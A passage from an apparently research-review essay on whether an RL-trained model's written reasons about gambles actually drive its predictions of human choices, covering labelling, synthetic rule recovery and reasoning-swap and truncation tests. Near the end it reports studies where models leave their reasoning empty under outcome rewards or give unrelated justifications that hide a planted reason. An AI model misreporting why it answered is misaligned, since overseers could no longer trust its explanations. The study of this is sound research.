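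Running the same labeller again would not show whether its labels are correct. In *Step-Tagging* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, labelled 1,000 reasoning steps five times, and its labels were highly consistent, with a kappa of 0.78. But a labeller that always mistakes one effect for another will repeat that error in every run. For the same reason, the setting that Zhu and colleagues used to make GPT-4.1 give nearly the same output each time does not show that its labels are correct.

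Clusters raise a similar problem, because someone has to name them. For *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a language model named 15 clusters that the researchers had found in another model's internal activity while it reasoned. A person then named the same clusters from examples, without seeing the first set of names. Eight pairs of names matched, six matched partly and one did not. Where the names differed, the person tended to describe the subject matter, as in "Calculate physical properties", and the language model tended to describe a mental operation. The researchers counted this in favour of the language model's names. But those names may also imply more psychology than was in the text. That would be a serious problem for a catalogue of cognitive biases, especially when the prompt calls for psychological terms.

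### Other ways to code reasoning

The same labeller can be used with a more careful scheme. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as verification, backtracking and breaking a problem into parts. For each element, they gave GPT-4.1 a definition, signs to look for, a three-level scale (absent, partly present, present) and worked examples. GPT-4.1 also had to mark the exact passage where it found the element, so a reader can check the label. To develop the instructions, two people scored a pilot set of human reasoning, and the researchers revised the prompts over several rounds.

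The scheme also corrects for length, because longer texts contain more elements of every kind. Zhu and colleagues mainly tracked labels over training as proportions, which avoids part of this problem. But a longer text could still have a different mix of labels if the extra elements were mostly arithmetic or mostly psychology.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues applied the scheme to about 192,000 chains of thought from 18 models and to 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. On a scale from 0 to 2, the people's reasoning averaged 1.02 for logical coherence when it led to a wrong answer and 1.81 when it led to a right one. For models on the same problems, the gap was only about 0.18. A model's text can apparently stay coherent when its reasoning fails, so sensible-looking reasons about a gamble are weak evidence that the prediction came from them. The human recordings are an imperfect standard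 because people leave out steps that have become automatic.

Both schemes record which kinds of reasoning appear, and neither can show by frequency alone which kinds help. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked at this directly for nine behaviours in 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models. They compared models with training in extended reasoning, called thinking models, with ordinary ones. For each behaviour they calculated what they call its lift:

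Lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

Thinking models expressed uncertainty more often than ordinary models, in roughly 25% to 85% of their answers compared with 4% to 28%. Answers that expressed uncertainty were less likely to be correct, by 14 percentage points for text problems and 16 for problems with images. This could be because models express more uncertainty about harder problems. To check, Nyandwi and colleagues had a thinking model and an ordinary one answer each of 250 math problems eight times, and compared answers to the same problem. The difference in accuracy almost disappeared for the thinking model and shrank to about 9 points for the ordinary one.

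The highest lift for text problems was around 80 points. Well-calibrated confidence, where a model expresses as much certainty as its reasoning supports, was one of the behaviours at that level, and thinking models were no better at it than ordinary ones. This lift should be treated with caution because GPT-4o, the language model that labelled the behaviours, could see the correct answers, which may have made a model's confidence look better justified when its answer was right. Of the text answers that GPT-4o labelled well calibrated, 99.6% were correct. Its agreement with three other language models was moderate on average, with kappas of 0.46 to 0.56, but it agreed 95% of the time with a manual check of six of the clearer behaviours in 120 chains of thought.

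The finding about uncertainty is still a reason to be careful when interpreting changes over training. Qwen referred to cognitive biases more often after reinforcement learning, and its predictions improved, but the additional references may not have contributed to the improvement. The researchers could easily calculate a version of lift for the gambles by having the model attempt each problem many times and checking whether attempts that mention loss aversion predict the human choices better than attempts that don't. Even a clear difference would only be a correlation, because something else in the attempt could lead to both the mention and the good prediction. Nyandwi and colleagues point out the same limitation in their own measure.

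### Ratings of the reasoning

Zhu and colleagues also checked the quality of the reasoning as a whole. They recruited 20 volunteers through a social media post aimed at local universities. Most of the volunteers were graduate students, half were in psychology or cognitive science, and on average they rated their own knowledge of risky choice at 3.5 out of 5. Each volunteer saw ten problems. For each one, they read a chain of thought from the backbone and one from the trained model, shown side by side in random order, and picked the more reasonable one.

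The volunteers chose the trained model's reasoning as more plausible in 61.5% of trials. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above 50% to about 72%, so the preference could be anywhere from negligible to fairly strong. Zhu and colleagues sensibly removed the final predictions so that accuracy would not sway the volunteers, but this also meant they could not judge whether the reasons supported the prediction. They did not see the labels either, so their choices are not evidence that GPT-4.1 named the biases correctly.

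For a larger test, GPT-4.1, acting as an expert on decision-making, scored the trained model's answers from 0 to 100 at successive stages of training. The scores rose slightly at first, levelled off and fell a little towards the end. Each score was meant to cover both the reasoning and the prediction, so a change could come from either. The scores also measure plausibility, and they aren't an independent check on the labels, since GPT-4.1 produced both. They did not closely track predictive accuracy either, barely rising while the typical prediction error more than halved.

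## Whether the labels recover a decision rule that is known in advance

Nobody knows exactly how the participants in the gambling experiment made their choices, so the labels for the model's reasons can't be checked against the truth. Synthetic data avoid this problem because the experimenter writes the decision rule. The experimenter uses the rule to calculate what share of imaginary people would take each option, then trains the model on those shares. If the labels can reveal the rule behind a set of choices, they should reveal this one.

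Psychologists already check mathematical models of behaviour this way. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends simulating choices from each candidate model, then checking whether the analysis identifies the model that produced them. In the central study, which Wilson also worked on as a senior author, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen on three synthetic data sets, using the same reinforcement learning method as before.

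### Choices that maximise expected value

In the first data set, everyone takes the option with the higher expected value, and each option gets 50% if the expected values are equal. The gamble with an expected value of $31.70 therefore gets a synthetic share of 100% when the alternative is $27 for sure.

The model soon wrote mostly about calculating and comparing expected values, and "expected value" became the dominant label. This label is correct, but the test is easy to pass because the same label also ranks first with human data.

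Zhu and colleagues rank 34 labels by frequency. Risk aversion is second, although nobody in these data is risk averse. Rational choice theory is third, followed by all-or-nothing thinking, black-and-white thinking, the certainty effect, herd behaviour and the bandwagon effect. "Risk neutrality", the usual term for choosing by expected value alone, is 29th.

Zhu and colleagues count rational choice theory and all-or-nothing thinking as correct identifications. The first seems fair, but the second describes the shares, which are 0% or 100% unless the expected values are equal, rather than the rule that produced them. Someone who compares $27 with $31.70 and takes the larger amount isn't thinking in extremes. Herd behaviour looks like a similar mistake. When everyone in these data chose the same option, it was because they had all done the same calculation, though a psychologist might well suspect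 that they were copying one another.

It is also odd that the model still mentioned risk aversion after training. Suppose it lowers its estimate for the gamble from 100% to 90% because some people are risk averse. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.9. Letting risk aversion affect the prediction lowers the reward unless the safer option also has the higher expected value, so training should have made such reasoning rarer. The remaining mentions probably made little difference to the predictions. For example, the model may have written a remark about risk aversion and then not used it.

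### Random shares

For the second data set, Zhu and colleagues drew each share at random between 0% and 100%, so there was no rule to find. The model ended up predicting 50% every time. This was the best it could do, because 50% is off by 25 percentage points on average and any other fixed prediction is off by more. The text it wrote became nonsense, often in a mixture of languages.

This shows that the training doesn't produce sensible reasons for just any data. Once every attempt predicts 50%, they all get the same outcome reward, and only the very weak pull towards the backbone favours readable text. But training can also fail without producing nonsense. The failed run on human data also ended in constant predictions of 50%, and its text stayed readable.

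### A preference for fewer outcomes

The third data set is the hardest test, because its rule is not one that the model or the labeller would be likely to name anyway. The imaginary people prefer the option with fewer possible outcomes and pay no attention to payoffs or probabilities. If option A has n_A outcomes and option B has n_B, the share choosing A is

n_B / (n_A + n_B)

The sure $27 has one outcome and the gamble has two, so 2/3 of people take the $27 and 1/3 take the gamble. (The formula printed in the paper has n_A in the numerator, which would give 1/3 for the simpler option, but the description in words makes the intended rule clear.) The shares would be the same if the gamble paid either $1,000 or nothing.

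The outcome reward rose towards 0.97 in training, which means an average error of about three percentage points. The model also wrote more about simplicity and complexity, for instance that people avoid options with too many uncertainties because these lead to decision fatigue. But "complexity aversion" rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the labels, so about five labels still ranked above the one that described the rule, even though the model's predictions were almost perfect. Any of those five that concerned payoffs, probabilities or attitudes to risk referred to factors that played no part in producing the data.

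The idea of complexity may have been slightly more common than its sixth place suggests. With human data, GPT-4.1 also used the labels "simplicity preference", "simplicity bias", "preference for simplicity" and "simplicity effect". If it varied its labels in the same way here and nobody merged them, the sixth-place label covers only some of the mentions of complexity.

A more serious problem is that an option with only one outcome is also a sure thing. A model could therefore do well on these data with a different rule, which predicts that 2/3 of people take any sure thing and otherwise predicts 50%. The table compares the two rules for three pairs of options. The second pair splits the gamble's $25 prize into $24 and $26, which adds an outcome but leaves the expected value at $31.70.

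| Option A | Option B | Share for A, fewer outcomes | Share for A, sure thing | Reward for the sure-thing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27 for sure | $25 (0.9), $92 (0.1) | 67% | 67% | 1.00 |
| $27 for sure | $24 (0.45), $26 (0.45), $92 (0.1) | 75% | 67% | 0.92 |
| $20 (0.5), $34 (0.5) | $24 (0.45), $26 (0.45), $92 (0.1) | 60% | 50% | 0.90 |

The sure-thing rule gets an average reward of 0.94 on these pairs, and a constant prediction of 50% would get 0.83, so a reward near 0.97 doesn't rule out that the model learned something close to the sure-thing rule. If it did, "certainty effect" would describe the model's predictions fairly well, even though it is the wrong label for the data.

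*OpenXAI: Towards a Transparent Evaluation of Model Explanations* (2022) raises this difficulty for synthetic data in general. A model trained on such data need not follow the rule that generated it, so an explanation that doesn't match the rule may still describe the model correctly. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, give the example of a model that seems to detect the word "lizard" but might be detecting either "lizard" or a made-up word that never appeared in testing. With the gambles, researchers could learn much more by testing the trained model on pairs like the first two in the table. If splitting a prize raises the model's estimate for the $27 from 67% to 75%, the number of outcomes affects its predictions, whatever reasons it writes.

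### Accurate predictions with wrong explanations

Still, the model could plausibly have learned the right rule and failed to put it into words. Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to sort short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether they contained a digit. For ten kinds of rule, it was right more than 90% of the time, even on inputs designed to cause errors. In 200 attempts, it never stated the rule correctly. GPT-4, which learned from examples in the prompt, stated its rule correctly about 72% of the time on the rules it handled best. Both models are old and sorted the strings without reasoning first, so a model that has to write before it predicts may not fail in the same way.

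In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, each of which depended on one to four of ten pieces of information. To separate prediction from explanation, they also trained some models to give the true reasons for their decisions, others to give false reasons, and the rest to give none. All the models followed their rules at least 95% of the time, so accuracy alone could not show whether a model's explanations were true.

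The researchers then had another language model guess each hidden rule from ten decisions. They scored its guesses by F1, which falls when a guess leaves out information that matters or includes information that doesn't. Reading the explanations raised the average score from 60% to 81% when they were true and lowered it from 64% to 56% when they were false.

### Where the extra labels come from

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra labels come from the prompt, which presented the task as one about human risky choice even when the choices were synthetic. The prompt's wording partly supports this. It casts the model as a psychological theorist and refers to "people" choosing between options, but it doesn't mention risk, gambling or bias. Risk appears only in the options themselves, which give chances of winning money.

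The remarks about risk could also be left over from the backbone, or the labeller could be responsible, since its prompt offers "Risk Aversion" as an example. Repeating the experiment with a neutral prompt could separate these explanations. The prompt could ask, for instance, what percentages a computer program assigned to the two options. If risk aversion disappeared from the text, the original prompt would be the likely cause.

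If they are right about the prompt, that would explain the extra labels in the synthetic experiments, but it would also cast doubt on the main result, because the model received the same prompt when it trained on human choices. Some of the "risk aversion" labels in that experiment could also come from the prompt. Presumably not all of them do, since people really are risk averse in many choices, but we can't work out how many from the ranking.

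Zhu and colleagues also interpret the changes in the labels as evidence that the model's reasons adapt to the training data. This interpretation is well supported. Loss aversion is the third most frequent label when the model is trained on human choices and the 13th when it is trained on choices that maximise expected value. Complexity aversion ranks 31st with human choices, with only 11 mentions, but about 6th when the training choices depend only on complexity.

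Saying that the labels identify the rule would be a much stronger claim. A researcher who had only the labels from the complexity experiment, and ranked explanations by how often they appeared, would consider about five others before complexity aversion. A psychologist reading the labels for human choices has the same problem, and nobody can tell them the right answer afterwards. They might do better to look at which labels increased most during training, since complexity aversion would have stood out by that measure. High counts would then not be enough evidence for expected value and risk aversion, because the model wrote about both before it had seen any human choices.

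### From a label back to a rule

Wilson and Collins simulated choices between two slot machines from five models of behaviour and recorded which model fitted each set of choices best. The probability that a model fitted best when it had produced the choices could be very different from the probability that it had produced the choices when it fitted best. A model that chose at random was always the best fit for its own choices, but it was also the best fit for many sets produced by the other models. When it fitted best, the probability that it had produced the choices was therefore only 54%, assuming that all five models were equally likely beforehand. The most complex model was the best fit for only 30% of its own sets, but when it did fit best, the probability that it had produced the choices was 97%.

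For labels, the corresponding quantities are a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The hit rate h is how often a label turns up when its rule produced the data, and the false-alarm rate f is how often it turns up when some other rule did. If the rule has probability p before anyone looks at the labels, then once the label has turned up its probability is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

If ten rules are equally likely, p is 0.1. A label with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.6 then raises the probability of its rule only from 10% to 14%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, it raises the probability to 67%. "Risk aversion" may well have a high false-alarm rate, since it was second on the list for data without any risk aversion. The rate for "complexity aversion" could be closer to 0.05. But three data sets, one of which had no rule, are far too few to estimate these rates.

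### What a full recovery test would involve

A proper test would involve training the model on many data sets with known rules and reporting both rates for every label. The researchers would have to decide beforehand when a label counts as present, for example when it applies to at least 10% of thoughts, and which labels are correct for each rule. They would also need neutral prompts for both the model and the labeller, and pairs of gambles for which the rules predict different choices. The random data could be used to check the labeller, which should return an empty list for nonsense.

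Some of the rules should be ones that no psychologist would propose. In *auto-psych*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested a system of language models that writes theories as computer programs and runs experiments to compare them. The system had to explain which sequences of coin flips look more random to people. The researchers included four "alien" rules, such as that a sequence looks more random the more heads it has, and ran each test five times. The system recovered the alien rules at least as well as the real theories, perhaps because the alien rules were simpler.

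In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether their system, AutoCog, could work out how simulated people chose between products with several expert ratings. It worked out the standard strategies from psychology and some strange ones, such as alternating between the options. For two other strange rules, one of which was to go against the majority of the ratings, it needed 20 rounds of experiments instead of five to come close to the simulated choices. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards established theories. The labels for the gambles could have a stronger bias of this kind, because GPT-4.1's instructions call for established terms, and a rule without an established name has no correct label.

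A recovery test also has to score the explanation separately from the predictions. Prystawski and colleagues scored recovery by how closely the responses matched, which doesn't show whether the system found the same rule or another with similar results. When they ran the system with human participants, it arrived at models that looked different from one another but made similar predictions. Jagadish and colleagues scored both predictions and explanations. Without noise, the better of AutoCog's two final theories predicted choices about as well as the true strategy did. A language model also rated how similar the theories' workings were to those of the true strategy, from 0 to 1, and the average rating was 0.70. That average appears to include the weaker theory from each run, so the better one probably scored higher.

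Replacing half of the simulated choices with coin flips lowered the similarity score to 0.60, and replacing three quarters lowered it to 0.53. This matters for the gambles because the human choices are noisy too, whereas the expected-value and complexity data sets contain no noise. Even a test with realistic noise would be easier than the real task if each data set came from a single rule. Wilson and Collins point out that successful recovery is a best case, since whatever produces human behaviour is probably more complicated than any model that researchers simulate.

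## Whether the prediction depends on the written reasons

In the complexity experiment, the model predicted almost perfectly while writing a good deal about factors that played no part in the data, so its predictions may not depend on what it writes. The most direct test is to change the text and see whether the prediction changes. Zhu and colleagues did this by swapping the reasoning between the trained model and its backbone.

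### Exchanging the reasoning

Both models first reasoned about the test problems and made predictions. Zhu and colleagues then cut the final prediction, a short formatted entry with the two percentages, from each response. They gave each model the other's reasoning and had it continue from there to its own prediction. They also gave the backbone the reasoning they had prompted the two fine-tuned versions of Qwen to write.

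| Who wrote the reasoning | Who made the prediction | Mean squared error | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Backbone | .0694 | 26 |
| Trained model | Backbone | .0212 | 15 |
| Trained model | Trained model | .0148 | 12 |
| Backbone | Trained model | .0695 | 26 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | Backbone | .0785 | 28 |
| Centaur-style fine-tuned model | Backbone | .0728 | 27 |

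Giving the backbone the trained model's text closed 88% of the gap between their errors. The backbone itself had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the text. When the trained model was given the backbone's text, it predicted no better than the backbone, so its training did not help it recover from poor reasoning.

Text from the fine-tuned models did not help the backbone predict, and text from the ordinary fine-tuned model made its predictions slightly worse. So training a model on these choices isn't enough to make its text useful to the backbone. But we don't know how well the fine-tuned models would have predicted after writing this text. They are accurate when they answer directly, and having to reason first may have made them less accurate.

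The statistical tests on the exchange appear to cover about 2,600 predictions, although two full passes over the test problems would give 2,924. Perhaps some responses ended without a readable prediction. The missing cases probably don't explain the effect, because it is so large.

### A number left in the text

The exchange shows that the prediction depends on information in the text, which could be the reasons or the answer. Zhu and colleagues removed only the formatted entry at the end, and one of the five kinds of reasoning they found in the model's text is the final prediction. If the trained model wrote "so roughly 70% of people will choose option B" just before the formatted entry, the backbone only had to copy the number. Even a phrase like "a clear majority" would rule out most bad predictions.

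The errors fit this explanation fairly well when the trained model is given the backbone's text. Its error (.0695) is then almost exactly the backbone's own (.0694), as we would expect if it copied the backbone's numbers. But when the backbone was given the trained model's text, it did noticeably worse than the trained model did with the same text. So either some of the trained model's texts don't contain the exact number or the backbone doesn't always copy it.

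If the prediction does come from a number in the text, the text still affects the prediction, but we have to ask whether the written reasons led to that number. The model might have arrived at it through the expected values and the remarks about risk, or it might have written those remarks and then produced a number that had little to do with them. We could easily check how much the numbers matter by deleting every sentence that contains a percentage or a verdict about the majority and repeating the exchange.

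Even without any leftover numbers, the exchange would not test the labels, because Zhu and colleagues swapped whole texts. The two models' texts differ in their arithmetic, length, remarks about psychology and conclusions. More accurate expected values could account for the whole improvement, in which case the sentences labelled "loss aversion" and "certainty effect" would have contributed nothing to it.

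### Changing one reason at a time

The missing experiment is the one imagined earlier with invented numbers, in which a researcher deletes a single labelled thought, such as the remark that some people want the guaranteed $27, and has the model predict again. To run it, the researcher would first remove any sentences that give away the prediction, and would average many predictions from each version of the text. For a label L, the effect is

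effect(L) = average of (prediction with the thought − prediction without it)

over all the thoughts with that label.

Reversing the thought would be more informative than deleting it. If the model's prediction for option B depends on the idea that people like certainty, replacing the sentence with "few people will care that the $27 is guaranteed" should raise the prediction. If deletion and reversal both move the prediction by the same small amount in the same direction, the model is probably reacting to the editing itself rather than to the sentence's meaning. Deleting an unrelated sentence of the same length would show how much editing alone moves the prediction.

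The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the text after the deleted sentence or have the model rewrite it. If the researcher keeps it, a later sentence may repeat the same idea, and the deletion will seem to have no effect. If the model rewrites it, the deleted idea may come back, or the new text may differ in other ways. Running both versions would help, since keeping the later text measures what the sentence itself adds, while rewriting it also includes the effect of the deletion on the later text.

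In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran something close to the deletion half of this experiment on other tasks. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 language models and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the models a single sentence alone and recorded how often it was enough to produce the original answer, which they call sufficiency. The results varied widely. Some are shown below for two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and solving simple mathematical word problems.

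| Model | Task | Removing a sentence changed the answer | One sentence was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mathematics | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reviews | 35.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Mathematics | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | Reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |

The figures for OpenAI's o4-mini look too extreme. A review has only two possible verdicts, so a model that guessed after seeing one sentence would still match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched its own in only 1.6% of cases. Many of its replies to the edited text may have contained no usable verdict and been counted as changed answers.

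Low necessity is also hard to interpret. The model Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematical problems when it reasoned first and 2% when it answered directly, so it clearly needed to write something before answering. Yet removing one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The sentences may overlap so much that the others make up for any missing one, and their effect would then appear only if several were deleted at once.

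Basu and Chakraborty also wrote artificial tasks to test when removing a single sentence changes the answer. They tested three models whose answers had mostly stayed the same after deletions on other tasks. When a review contained a single cue, such as one negative word, removing a sentence changed the answer in 3% to 18% of cases. When the cues conflicted, as with terrible acting and a beautiful story, the range was 28% to 35%. Many gambles also have conflicting cues, with a guaranteed amount on one side and a higher expected value on the other, so deletions might have a measurable effect there. Predictions about gambles can also reveal smaller effects, because a percentage can move by two or three points while a verdict on a review can only flip or stay the same.

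### Following a text without needing it

A model can follow its written reasons without needing them, much as someone who knows the way may still follow the directions on their phone and take a wrong turn when the directions are wrong. The exchange is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that models trained to answer directly, without writing reasons, predict these choices just as well.

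The reinforcement-learning model may have learned to predict a percentage directly from the gambles, as the fine-tuned models did, and its text may partly report the result. Or it may have learned only to write good text and derive its prediction from that text. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by making the trained model answer without writing any reasoning first. An error near .0148 would mean that it doesn't need the text, and an error near .0694 would mean that its skill depends on what it writes. Zhu and colleagues do not report this test.

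### Cutting the text short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, applied a more gradual version of it to other tasks. They cut a model's reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far it was from its final position. Suppose the full text has T tokens. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer when it has to answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability of that answer after the whole text. The causal importance of the reasoning is

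CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), with k running from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the model's final answer or something else, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With these logarithms, the divergence is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

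Suppose a model only has to name the option that most people choose, and it answers B. To keep the sum short, we cut its text in four places rather than after every token. The table gives invented probabilities for two models that write the same text. In one, the probability of B rises gradually, while the other favours B from the start.

| Last sentence before the cut | Gradual model: probability of B | Divergence | Early model: probability of B | Divergence |
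|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $27 is guaranteed | 0.20 | 0.397 | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| A's expected value is $27 | 0.30 | 0.296 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B's expected value is $31.70 | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B's is higher | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Average (causal importance) | | 0.177 | | 0.001 |

GPT-4.1 would give both texts the same labels, because they are the same text. Yet only the gradual model's answer depends on it.

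If the first of ten sentences settles the answer, most of the later cuts add nothing to the sum, so the measure gives a low score even though that sentence was decisive. A high score doesn't show that the meaning of the text matters, because each cut also removes some of the computation that the network does while writing. For the gambles, it would make sense to replace the divergence with the difference in percentage points between the early and final predictions. Otherwise a model that moved from 70% to 71% would count as having changed its answer.

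Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency, in a different sense from Basu and Chakraborty's. They deleted the answer from the reasoning wherever it appeared, and gave the rest to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which acted as a verifier. The verifier followed the reasoning to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 if they don't.

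A text is sufficient if a reader can work out the model's answer from it alone. A vague text such as "compare the options and consider how people feel about risk" would usually fail this test, because the reader would also need to know the options. A text about gambles that repeats all the payoffs might pass easily, whether or not the model used it. Sufficiency is therefore different from causal importance, which depends on how the model uses its text.

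### What training did to the reasons

Yu and colleagues studied training similar to that of Zhu and colleagues. They used the same reinforcement learning method and an outcome reward, on a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-3B. But the tasks were 40 kinds of puzzle with answers that a program can check, such as rotating a grid of numbers, unscrambling letters and solving small sudokus. None involved predicting human choices.

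Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell in 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 in 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell in 63% of the tasks where accuracy improved by less. Clear and useful reasoning tended to persist in tasks that began with it but rarely developed in the others.

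In an extreme case, by the end of its training on one kind of puzzle, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, was writing "reasoning process here" instead of its reasoning. The prompt had used these words to mark where the reasoning should go.

Yu and colleagues suspected that models could solve many of these puzzles without written reasoning, so they also trained the model to answer directly. The model that wrote reasons was about 5 points less accurate than the one that answered directly on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate on the other tasks.

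By this standard, the gambles look like a task where the text isn't needed, because the models that write none predict just as well. The comparison is a little unfair, since Zhu and colleagues trained those models by fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The exchange also suggests that the text is needed, because replacing the text about gambles made a very large difference, while cutting the text made little difference for the puzzles with low causal importance. But replacing a text is a harsher test than cutting it, because it can add errors as well as remove information. The backbone's text may contain a wrong number, and a model that could have answered correctly without any text might still copy it.

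The results for the puzzles may not hold for a larger model or a different subject. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same size as the backbone in the gambling study, more tasks ended with high sufficiency, although causal importance was still close to zero in some. On difficult math problems, training the 3-billion-parameter model raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

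Basu and Chakraborty reach nearly the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. Among the 16 models they compared, o4-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest necessity, and they credit this to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But the 16 models come from many companies and differ in much more than this kind of training. The two versions of DeepSeek-R1 also appear to be smaller models trained to imitate the full model's reasoning, which is supervised fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues measured the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so their results are better evidence of its effect.

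### Making the answer depend on the text

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks where both measures were near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They then fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning in these solutions but not on the answers.

| Worked solutions | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
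|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. So the model could use written reasoning on these puzzles, but reinforcement learning alone had not led it to do so.

The other remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward, for example

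reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

where β sets how much causal importance counts. This raised both causal importance and sufficiency, even when the reward included only one of them, and left accuracy about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also computed a stricter version after removing anything that paraphrased the question. It still improved.

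Such a reward would be fairly simple to add to the training on gambles, and it would probably make the predictions depend more on the text, but it wouldn't make every remark about a bias affect the prediction. A model could score well by giving no hint of its prediction until the last few sentences, and the remark about loss aversion near the top could still have no effect. Worked solutions would teach the model to reason like whoever wrote them, because nobody knows the correct reasoning for a human choice.

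### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Truncating the reasoning also shows when a model arrives at its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer before the first sentence of their reasoning and again after every sentence. With Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to write long reasoning, the answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change that lasted.

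These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, counting even brief changes.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens written after the last change | Share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 647 | 41% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 555 | 36% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 148 | 65% |
| Mathematical problems with numerical answers | 19.4% | 847 | 43% |

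The gambles also call for a number, and in about four out of five of those problems the answer changed at least once. This may be because a number is hard to guess correctly, whereas a model picking from four options will sometimes start with the one it ends with. Whatever the reason, the 32% is not evidence that predictions about gambles are usually settled in advance.

Some of the changes are also noise, because a model that gives two answers similar probabilities will switch between them when it picks its tokens at random. Datta and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting only answers that stayed the same for several sentences in a row. For the numerical problems, this reduced the average number of changes from 7.2 to 1.6.

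Text written after the last change to the model's answer can't be why the model arrived at that answer. The text may still be useful as a check, since the answer could have turned out to be wrong. If the trained model settles on 71% after comparing the expected values and then writes three paragraphs about psychology, most of the bias labels would come from those paragraphs, even though they didn't contribute to the prediction.

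How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on how hard the question is for it. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compared three ways of guessing a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The first forced the model to answer at that point, as Datta and colleagues did. The second used a probe, a small program that learns to predict the answer from the network's internal activity. The third had a separate language model read the text so far and guess the final answer.

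On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers often revealed the final answer from the start, well before a reader could tell it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes, the forced answers and the reader all started with low accuracy and improved together, so the text reflected the model's actual progress. Smaller models also needed more of their reasoning to answer the same questions, presumably because they found them harder. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping the reasoning once a probe was 95% confident cut the number of tokens by 68% on the recall questions and 33% on the science questions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

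The gambles are hard to place on this scale. The backbone was poor at predicting human choices, so the task was hard for it, but training may have made the task closer to recall. If so, the reasoning could have been important early in training, when the model was learning which considerations led to good predictions, and less important by the end, when Zhu and colleagues counted the labels. Forcing answers from versions of the model saved at several stages of training would show whether this happened.

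### Planting a thought

A researcher can also add a thought that the model would never have written, rather than remove text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 lists that almost always included a particular name, such as Einstein on the list of scientists. Then they started the model's reasoning with a sentence to the effect that it must leave out that name, and let the model continue.

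The sentence came with either an absurd reason, that the model hates humans, or a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name. Hao and colleagues collected 100 answers per list from each model under each condition, 45,000 in all. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein, and another language model judged whether the reply acknowledged the planted reason.

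| Model | Planted reason | Name still on the list | Reply acknowledged the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Absurd | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Absurd | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Absurd | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without a planted sentence, the name appeared more than 99% of the time, so the reasoning text can affect what these models answer. When the models did not acknowledge the planted reason, they usually gave a respectable but unrelated one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

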